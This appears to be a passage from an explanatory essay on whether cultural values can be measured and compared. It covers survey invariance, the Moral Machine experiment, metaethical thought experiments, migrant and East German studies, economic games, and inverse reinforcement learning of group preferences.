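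Schwartz uses one set of values for individuals and another for countries. *Are individual level and country level value structures different* compared the two levels directly, using one of his questionnaires in 53 and then 66 countries. The structures were substantially similar but not quite the same, partly because there were few countries and partly because individual questions shifted position between the levels. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke object to using averages at all, because they conceal how far the values of people in the same culture conflict. They propose using the whole distribution of individual values instead, which would reveal the two camps in the example.

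### How much do countries differ?

Most of the variation in values lies within countries. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three datasets that measure values in different ways: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people from World Values Survey samples in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement about priorities across countries, and concluded that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values. People everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, competence and relationships. Only conformity roughly fit the pattern expected of a culturally shared value, with agreement within cultures and differences between them.

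The ranking of values also varies surprisingly little across cultures. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) found widespread agreement on the ranking across 13 nations. Schwartz and Cieciuch's later data gave a similar order, with benevolence, self-direction and universalism near the top and power at the bottom.

These findings depend on which questions people are asked. *Cross-cultural differences in a global "Survey of World Views"* collected answers from 8,883 people, almost all students, in 33 countries, using items from nearly 50 measures. Countries differed most on religion, family roles, everyday norms and ethnic nationalism, and less on standard measures of values. The Inglehart–Welzel map relies heavily on questions about God, abortion and homosexuality, where countries differ a lot, while Schwartz asks about motives that nearly everyone has to some degree.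 Some researchers can therefore find large cultural differences and others small ones, and both can be right about their own data.

People who agree about broad motives could also disagree about what those motives require. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* tested this by asking people in different countries for examples of each value. Examples usually varied more within countries than between them, and participants could match most examples from another country to the right value. This gives some support to reusing features across countries, though people can recognise an example of a value without agreeing on how much the value matters.

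Sorting people into types is another way to describe the differences. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converted the answers of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents into scores on Schwartz's ten values and found five clusters. The largest, called "Curious Idealist", contains 37% of people and scores high on stimulation and self-direction. In this analysis, countries differ mainly in how many people of each type they contain. But the second-largest cluster, with 24% of people, has the most subdued scores across all ten values. Some of its members may care less about everything, while others may avoid the high end of a rating scale.

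### When the same answer reflects different values

Psychologists have a standard way of checking whether a questionnaire works alike in different groups. They model the answers as

x = τ + Λη + ε

Here x lists a person's answers, and η lists the strengths of the values behind them, which nobody observes directly. The loadings, Λ, measure how much each answer rises when a value becomes one unit stronger. The intercepts, τ, are the average answers of people whose values in η are all zero, and ε is everything else that affects an answer, including chance. Researchers distinguish three levels of measurement invariance by how much of this model can be identical across groups.

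- **Configural invariance** requires the same pattern of loadings, so that each question reflects the same value in every group. It fails if wanting to be wealthy expresses a desire for power in one country and for security in another. If it holds, researchers can say that the same list of values organises people's answers.
- **Metric invariance** also requires the loadings to be equal in size. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether valuing tradition has a stronger link with voting in one country than in another. If a loading were 1 in one country and 0.5 in the other, the same real difference between two people would look half as large in the second country.
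- **Scalar invariance** requires equal intercepts too. Two people with equally strong values then give the same answers on average, wherever they live, so researchers can compare national averages.

Suppose people in two countries, North and South, value tradition equally, with an average η of 2. Three questions measure η, each with a loading of 1. In South, the yearly festival is a public holiday with free food, so even people who care little about tradition say they love going.

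| Question | Intercept, North | Average answer, North | Intercept, South | Average answer, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping family customs | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Following religious practices | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Attending the festival | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Mean of the three | | 4.0 | | 4.4 |

An analyst who compares the means will conclude that South is more traditional. A test of scalar invariance would detect the mistake, because a real difference in η would raise all three answers by the same amount, but only one is higher.

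The test would miss a bias that affected every question equally. Suppose people in South consider it polite to agree, and this adds 0.4 to all three answers. The intercepts are now 0.4 higher, but a model with equal intercepts and an average η of 2.4 fits the data just as well. In general,

τ + Λ(η + c) = (τ + Λc) + Λη

so no set of answers can distinguish a value that is stronger by c from intercepts that are higher by Λc. Scalar invariance is a test of whether the questions are consistent with each other, and researchers have to assume that they aren't all biased in the same way.

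Schwartz and Cieciuch reduce this problem in parts of their analysis by subtracting each person's average rating across all the values. This removes a general tendency to agree, but also any real difference in how much people care about things overall. The 19 resulting scores must add up to zero, so at most 18 of them are independent.

### What the tests found

For Schwartz's values, the first two levels of invariance mostly hold, but the third doesn't. Schwartz and Cieciuch measured each model's fit on an index with a maximum of 1. They accepted an extra requirement if it lowered the index by no more than 0.01 and other measures agreed. For self-transcendence, requiring equal loadings in all 49 groups lowered the index from 0.953 to 0.947, and requiring equal intercepts lowered it to 0.877. The results for openness to change and conservation were similar, while self-enhancement came close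 to metric invariance only after adjustments. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore warn against comparing national averages.

They do say that metric invariance is enough to compare how countries rank values, but the festival example is a reason to be cautious about this too. If South's average for benevolence were 4.2, the raised intercept would put tradition above benevolence in South and below it in North, even though people's values were the same.

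The shorter, 21-item questionnaire in the European Social Survey does worse. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, researchers using it had to merge some neighbouring values, which left seven distinct values instead of ten. Those seven reached metric but not scalar invariance across countries. One response is to require only that intercepts be approximately equal. If they differ by at most 0.1 and the loadings are 1, unequal intercepts can't explain all of a 0.5 difference between two national averages.

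José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the dimensions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016). They found little evidence that the scales measured the same thing in all the countries. The scales were more comparable among rich Western democracies, so the dimensions may be a better description of how opinions go together there than elsewhere.

Welzel and Inglehart replied the same year in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*. They argued that this kind of test suits scales whose questions all reflect one underlying cause, while their indices combine separate ingredients that need not go together in every country. A cost-of-living index can likewise include bread and rent even if their prices move independently. They also pointed out that national scores on their indices strongly predict other things, such as how democratic a country is,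 which would be surprising if the scores were meaningless.

Their reply is a reasonable defence of the map as a summary of countries, but it is less help in identifying dimensions of value. If an index is just a sum of items that researchers chose, it is the same in every country by definition and may not correspond to anything that organises people's values. Two people with the same score could also want quite different things. For example, one might trust other people and oppose abortion rights, while the other is suspicious of people and supports abortion rights. The index's high correlation with democracy doesn't help a machine distinguish between them.

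### Choices about runaway cars

People can report what matters to them in a questionnaire, but their choices show what they will give up for it. The largest cross-cultural collection of moral choices comes from *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) by Edmond Awad and colleagues. Visitors to a website decided which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million of these decisions.

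The scenes varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old people
- women or men
- higher or lower social status
- fitter or less fit people
- people crossing legally or illegally
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

Because the website varied these factors at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one raised a character's chance of being spared, averaged over the others. The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their nine estimates and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America, had a weaker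 preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women over men.

This design avoids the town's problem, where safety and privacy scores always moved together. But nine factors can reveal at most nine dimensions, however many countries take part, and finding three clusters doesn't mean there are three dimensions. If people in some country tried to spare those with dependent relatives, the experiment would have no factor for it. The results might instead show a preference for middle-aged adults over the elderly, and a concern for families would be mistaken for a preference about age.

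The website also forced people to choose between the two sides. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), let people treat both sides equally, and most then preferred to ignore features such as sex and social status. Small average preferences on such features may therefore come from people who would rather have ignored them.

Each country's estimates are also averages over volunteers, who were disproportionately young, educated men. The same average could come from a population that shares a mild preference or from one that is deeply split.

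### Using one culture's data for another

Developers who lack data from one country may use data from a similar country instead. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects estimates of people's values. Its dataset, Re³Culture, covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 from each country. Participants filled in value questionnaires, including a 21-item version of Schwartz's, answered questions about realistic situations, and ranked the values behind their answers.

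The researchers treated all the data from a country as the best available estimate of its values and measured how far other estimates departed from it. Data from another country gave a worse estimate than a random subset of people from the right country, even when that subset was smaller. For estimating values in South Korea, a sample of South Koreans would thus be better than a larger sample of Japanese people.

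Recruiting only one demographic group from the right country also shifted the estimates. On Schwartz's values, the average gap between demographic groups within a country was 0.306, not much smaller than the 0.354 between countries. These countries are all in Asia, and three share a Confucian heritage, so gaps with more distant cultures could be larger. Some of the 0.354 may also reflect different intercepts rather than different values, because participants answered in different cultural settings.

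Language models were poor substitutes for people. Asking a model to answer as a member of the culture helped, but its answers still varied less than people's did and matched some groups better than others. In most of the cultures, the model's answers were closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older adults, and closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what they personally valued. Zhang and colleagues compared 106 models with national populations and found that most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

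Even participants' own questionnaires were of limited use in predicting how they would rank values in specific situations. Yao and colleagues used each participant's general ranking of values to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a given situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model had to translate the participants' own value labels into Schwartz's ten, which probably added errors, but the participants' priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity had more weight than self-direction in questions about law and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but much less in questions about personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). A single list of ten weights can't represent these changes unless the features also describe the kind of situation.

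The dataset also contains similar verdicts reached for different reasons. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean emphasised accurate, verifiable information, while the Chinese participant emphasised public safety and social order. They would probably disagree about a proposal to ban true but alarming news.

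### Do the words pick out the same value?

If two communities apply the word "right" to different acts, they might disagree about one value or have two different values in mind. *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991), by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, presents a well-known thought experiment about this from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

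They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. The inhabitants also call it "water". If a visitor from Earth says "water is H₂O" and a local denies it, they don't really disagree, because each is talking about a different liquid. What a word refers to depends on what it is connected to in the speaker's surroundings.

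Richard Boyd had proposed a similar account of moral words, on which "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates how people use the word over time. Horgan and Timmons suppose that the consequences of actions regulate the use of moral words on Earth. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" for the same purposes, to decide what to do and to praise or blame each other, but conformity to certain duties regulates how they use the words. The difference might arise because Twin Earthers feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily.

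Suppose an Earthling says it is right to break a promise to help more people, and a Twin Earther says it is wrong. If Boyd's account is correct, both statements can be true, because their moral words refer to different properties, just as "water" did. But Horgan and Timmons think the speakers clearly disagree about what to do. They conclude that a moral word's meaning can't simply depend on which property regulates its use.

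David Plunkett and Tim Sundell offered a way to resist this in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013). They argue that people can truly disagree even when they mean different things by a word. Two cooks may know exactly how much chilli is in a soup and still argue about whether the word "spicy" should apply to it, because the answer will decide whether they add more. The Earthling and the Twin Earther could likewise be arguing about which property they should call "right" and use to guide their actions. This would explain why they seem to disagree even if their words refer to different things. It doesn't establish that Boyd's account is correct, though, and people who argue about right and wrong rarely think they are arguing about words.

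Measurement invariance can't settle this question. When rating ways of sharing money, one community might call equal shares fair, while another might call shares in proportion to work fair. If everyone in the survey's examples did the same amount of work, the two communities could give identical answers and pass the test at all three levels. Their answers would differ only when the survey included unequal work. If one of two bakers did 80% of the baking, for example, the first community would split 100 euros equally, and the second would give that baker 80 euros.

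The new question would reveal the difference, but we still wouldn't know whether the communities had different theories of one value or separate values with the same name. A questionnaire can also fail the test when the meanings match. In the festival example, people in both countries could mean the same thing by "tradition".

A machine that only has to predict the communities' choices doesn't have to answer the philosophical question. It can use one feature for equal shares and another for shares in proportion to work, and estimate how much weight each community gives them. The question matters in practice when someone from one community asks the machine to divide the money fairly among people from both.

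## Can values be told apart from institutions and beliefs?

Two societies can hold the same values and still act differently. Their institutions, such as laws, markets and pension systems, may give people different options, or people may hold different beliefs about what each option leads to. Suppose adults in one country regularly send their ageing parents 100 euros. They give their parents' comfort a weight of 2, and the money raises that comfort by 0.8, so the gift is worth 1.6 to them, more than the 1 they lose by giving up the money. In a second country nobody sends anything, and there are three possible explanations.

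| Explanation | Weight on parents' comfort | Improvement people expect | Worth of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People care less about their parents | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The state pays pensions, so 100 euros changes little | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| People wrongly think their parents are well off | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In every row, the gift is worth less than it costs, so nobody gives. If a newspaper reported how poor the parents really were, only the people in the third row would start giving.

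### Brandt and the Hopi

The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a difference that was purely one of values. In the 1940s he interviewed Hopi people in Arizona, and he described the results in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. Adults did not object, though Brandt thought most white Americans would have. He looked for a belief that could explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or that animals receive some reward after death, but found none. He concluded, with some hesitation, that the two groups had different basic attitudes to animal suffering.

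Brandt could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about. His "hard questions" also perplexed some of the Hopi, so their answers may not reliably reflect what they believed. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams later objected that an outsider can hardly ever be sure that two cultures understand an act the same way. Interviews in one community also can't show what its members would think under other institutions. If children there have to learn to kill animals for food, for instance, adults may tolerate rough play for practical reasons.

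### Migrants and their children

Economists have tried to separate culture from institutions by studying migrants, who leave their old country's laws and labour markets but may keep its values. If migrants from different countries still differ after settling in the same place, the institutions there can't fully explain the difference.

Fernández and Fogli (2009), in *Culture*, applied this to American women whose parents were immigrants. They measured each woman's cultural background by past rates of childbearing and women's employment in her country of ancestry. These rates helped predict how much the women worked and how many children they had, even after controlling for education and their husbands' characteristics. In the 2005 working paper, they also found a stronger effect for ethnic groups whose members tended to live in the same neighbourhoods.

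Luttmer and Singhal (2011) studied 6,249 immigrants who had moved between 32 countries, nearly all of them European. A survey asked them how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the government should reduce differences in income. Luttmer and Singhal fitted the equation

pref_i = β₁ · pref_b + X_i · β₂ + θ_r + ε_i

Here pref_i is the immigrant's answer, pref_b is the average answer of natives in the country of birth, and X_i contains personal characteristics such as age, income and education. The term θ_r is the same for everyone who lives in country r, so it includes the effects of that country's institutions, and ε_i is everything else.

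The estimated β₁ was 0.34. If two immigrants in Sweden are alike on everything in X, but one comes from a country where the average answer is 4 and the other from a country where it is 3, the equation predicts that the first will answer 0.34 higher. This effect was about as large as that of household income. Among people born in the country where they lived, but with at least one immigrant parent, the corresponding estimate was 0.23.

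Immigrants from countries that favour redistribution were also more likely to vote for parties whose supporters favour it, so the survey results can't come only from differences in how people answer questions. Such differences are the usual worry when a questionnaire lacks measurement invariance.

The main objection is that migrants choose whether to leave and where to go. If people who like redistribution move to countries that have a lot of it, the equation will understate the effect of culture, because θ_r will absorb some of it. The more serious possibility is that people from some countries have unrecorded reasons to expect more from the welfare state. Adding hundreds of control variables lowered the estimate only to 0.29, but Luttmer and Singhal acknowledge they can't rule out selection on things they didn't observe.

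Even a perfect version of this design would separate culture from institutions but not values from beliefs. Fernández and Fogli say that both "belief and preference components" of the old country's culture may matter in the new one. Luttmer and Singhal count lasting beliefs, such as the belief that luck determines income, as part of culture. An immigrant who thinks the poor are unlucky and one who thinks they are lazy might disagree about taxes even if they care equally about people who can't help being poor.

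Slow learning about the new country doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, since β₁ was 0.48 among more recent arrivals but still 0.26 among immigrants who had lived there for more than 20 years. The effect was also much stronger for immigrants with many compatriots around them (0.68) than for those with few (0.19). Living among compatriots may help people keep their old values, but some of what looks like a value carried from abroad may instead be a response to the customs and expectations of these neighbours.

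### Germany after 1990

German reunification changed the institutions around people who stayed where they were. East Germany had a communist government until 1990, when it adopted West Germany's political and economic system almost overnight. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) compared East and West Germans using about 18,400 responses to a household survey from 1997 and 2002. The survey asked whether the state or private forces should provide financial security in five situations: unemployment, illness, old age, raising a family and needing care.

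Depending on the situation, East Germans in 1997 were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to choose the state. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared people who answered in both years and attributed about two thirds of the narrowing to people changing their minds, and the rest to older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood.

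They also tried to remove the effect of economic interest. East Germany was poorer and received large transfers from the West, and these differences explained about a quarter of the gap on average. They then tested whether one belief explained the gap. East Germans were 11 points more likely to agree that social conditions determined their possibilities in life, and people who agreed were more likely to favour the state. But adjusting for this belief made the gap only slightly smaller.

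That rules out one belief as the main explanation, but others could matter. An East German who has never had private insurance may care about security and independence as much as a West German does, but doubt that the company would pay. The survey question was about who should provide security, so the answers depend on what people expect from each provider as well as on what they value.

Attributing the gap to communism assumes that East and West Germans would otherwise have been alike. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln point out that average incomes in the two regions were almost identical before the war. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, collected more detailed data and found large differences. In the election of December 1924, left-wing parties won 40.6% of the vote in the counties that later became East Germany and 25.4% in those that became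 West Germany. The eastern counties also had more industrial workers, fewer self-employed people and lower church attendance. The later border mostly followed old provincial boundaries, so it separated regions that already had distinct histories.

About a fifth of East Germans left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. They were better educated than the West Germans they joined, and a later survey found that they wanted a smaller role for the state. Their departure could have raised average support for a larger state role in the East without changing anyone's values.

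Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that individuals changed their answers after 1990, which wouldn't have happened if migration had merely sorted people with fixed preferences. They also point out that the gap was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longer. On unemployment, the gap was 11 points among people born after 1975 and 21 points among those born by 1930. On old age, it was 3 points in the younger group and 49 in the older group.

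The first reply is stronger than the second. A difference that already existed in 1924 and faded with each generation would also be largest among older people. Changes in people's answers show that attitudes respond to something in their circumstances, but they can't show how much of the original gap communism caused.

### The same game in fifteen societies

Another approach is to give people in different societies the same options. In *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported experiments in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The main experiment was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to more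 than half. They tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living depended more on cooperation beyond the family.

The rules and stakes were comparable everywhere, but players could still expect different responses. Suppose a woman has ten coins to divide and cares only about her own share. If she thinks the other player will always accept five coins but will accept two only 40% of the time, she will offer five, because that earns her five coins, while offering two earns her 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 on average. With the same values, she will offer two if she thinks the other player will accept two 90% of the time, because that offer then earns her 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on average.

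Experimenters can remove this belief with the dictator game, in which the second player has to accept whatever the first gives. Henrich's team used it in a few of the societies. Customs from outside the experiment are harder to remove, so people playing by the same rules were not all in the same situation. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players rejected offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift there can create an obligation to repay it later, so these players may have been refusing a debt. Orma herders in Kenya recognised another of the games as *harambee*, their custom of collecting contributions for village projects.

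The link with markets can also be explained in different ways. Trading with strangers may teach people to value fairness towards them, or people who already value it may find it easier to trade. Or players may have applied whatever everyday rule seemed to fit the game, in which case their choices reflect a custom and are weak evidence of how much they care about the other player.

### When institutions change values

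In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), the economist Samuel Bowles argued that markets and other institutions shape what people want as well as what they can get. Institutions affect how people interpret a situation and whether they act from duty or for a reward. They also affect which norms spread, what people practise each day and how they bring up their children. Some of these effects can alter behaviour without changing values, but others, such as changes in upbringing, may alter the values themselves.

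This is a problem for the method of inferring one person's values from choices in several environments, because the method requires those values to stay the same. For example, Ella's choices between the town and the village gave the equation 0.9y + 0.1m = 0.9, where y is her reward for a year in the town (true value 1) and m is what she gains by moving there (true value 0). Suppose a new law makes every tenancy in the area so insecure that next year counts only 0.5 for her. Her choices under the new law give the analyst a second equation, which should be 0.5y + 0.5m = 0.5.

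But suppose Ella grows fonder of the town by 0.02 a year. If the analyst observes her ten years after the law, y is 1.2 and the right-hand side of the second equation is 0.6. Assuming her values haven't changed, the analyst calculates that y is about 0.98 and m about 0.23. The analyst wrongly concludes that Ella enjoys moving to the town, and misses that she has come to like living there more.

If values change slowly, the simplest remedy is to observe people soon after their circumstances change. One year after the law, the same calculation gives a y of almost exactly 1 and an m of about 0.02, a tenth of the earlier error. But people may not yet understand their new circumstances. In 1990, few East Germans could have known much about private insurance. If the analyst waits until people are better informed, their values may have changed.

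The analyst can also treat the change as one more unknown. By observing Ella both one year and ten years after the law, the analyst can work out that her liking for the town grows by 0.02 a year, and then that y was originally 1 and m was 0. This works only if the analyst is right about what changed, because Ella would have made the same choices if her enjoyment of moving to the town had grown by 0.02 a year instead.

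Projections of convergence also depend on the assumed pace of change. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln projected that East and West German views would converge 20 to 40 years after reunification if the gap kept closing at a constant speed. A gap that fell from 16 points in 1997 to 12 in 2002, which is within the range they found, would reach zero in 2017 at a constant speed. If it instead shrank by a quarter every five years, it would still be about 5 points in 2017.

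The second assumption fits later evidence better. In *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023) found that East Germans still favoured redistribution more than West Germans did 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed considerably. Even young East Germans were more favourable to the state than their western peers, which they attribute to transmission between generations. A model of change that included only people's own experience of institutions would miss this.

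An institution also doesn't seem to change all of people's values at the same rate. East Germans born by 1930 spent at least 30 years longer under communism than those born after 1975. If the whole difference between these age groups came from those extra years, each year would have added at most a third of a point to the gap on unemployment but up to one and a half points on old age. Part of the old-age figure may reflect need, since older East Germans had little chance to save privately for retirement. An analyst would therefore have to estimate a separate rate for each value, which takes more data and more varied histories than estimating the values alone.

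### Learning a group's values from a cooking game

Researchers have rarely applied inverse reinforcement learning to real data from different cultural groups, where these problems arise. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. The study recruited 300 people in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The researchers expected Latino participants to behave more altruistically, because earlier research had described Latino culture as more collectivist.

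Each participant played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, making onion soup for 60 seconds at a time. In the first round, they had a convenient kitchen, while the chef next door had to walk much further for onions. Participants could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this took time they could have used to make soup. They didn't know that the other chef was a computer program. Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup on average, and White participants shared 0.14. Sharing varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21 respectively.

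The researchers cut the first round into 2,958 short recordings, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. For each group, they trained a small neural network to assign rewards that would lead a simulated player to behave as the group did. They chose the network's 18 numerical inputs themselves, including the player's position and whether the other chef had an onion. On a scale where onions in the player's own pot were worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino model and 0.08 in the White model.

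Oliveira and colleagues then transferred these two weights to a new problem, where a simulated agent repeatedly decides whether to give money to a poorer one. They linked onions to money by hand. The agent with the Latino weights donated more often. This shows that a learned reward function can produce behaviour in a task unlike the one it was learned from, but no people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ there.

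It is also unclear whether 0.27 and 0.08 measure values. All the participants lived in the United States and played under the same rules, so differences in national institutions are an unlikely explanation. But Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure what participants believed about the other player or intended towards it. Someone might share because they care about the other player, because they expect a favour in return, or because the other player's calls for help suggest that players should share. All three motives would raise the same weight.

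In the second round, participants had the inconvenient kitchen, and a random half of them received onions from the other chef. Back in the convenient kitchen for the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as they had in the first round, while the others hardly changed. A model trained on the third round would presumably have given the first group a higher weight on the other chef's onions. It seems more likely that the help changed their expectations or their sense of what was normal than that their values changed so much within a few minutes.

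The two groups also differed in gender balance. Women made up 78% of the White group but 52% of the Latino group, and men shared more than women. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that the effect of gender was twice as large as the difference between the two groups. If men shared 0.20 more onions per soup than women, the difference in gender balance alone would produce a gap of about 0.05, half of what the researchers measured. They confirmed that Latino participants shared significantly more, but they trained the models on each group's recordings without adjusting for gender. In the earlier version, gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing, so either group's average would poorly predict how much most of its members shared.

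Finally, both models learned from a single kitchen, so it is hard to tell whether a player likes handing over onions or likes the other chef having them. In the same way, we could not tell from Ella's choices whether she liked arriving in the town or living there. The researchers had already designed six other layouts, in which sharing takes more or less effort, but used them only to test the simulated agents. If people played in those kitchens too, we could see from their choices how much effort they would make to help. Asking them beforehand what they expected from the other chef, and telling some of them that it was a computer program, would help to separate concern for the other player from hope of getting something in return.
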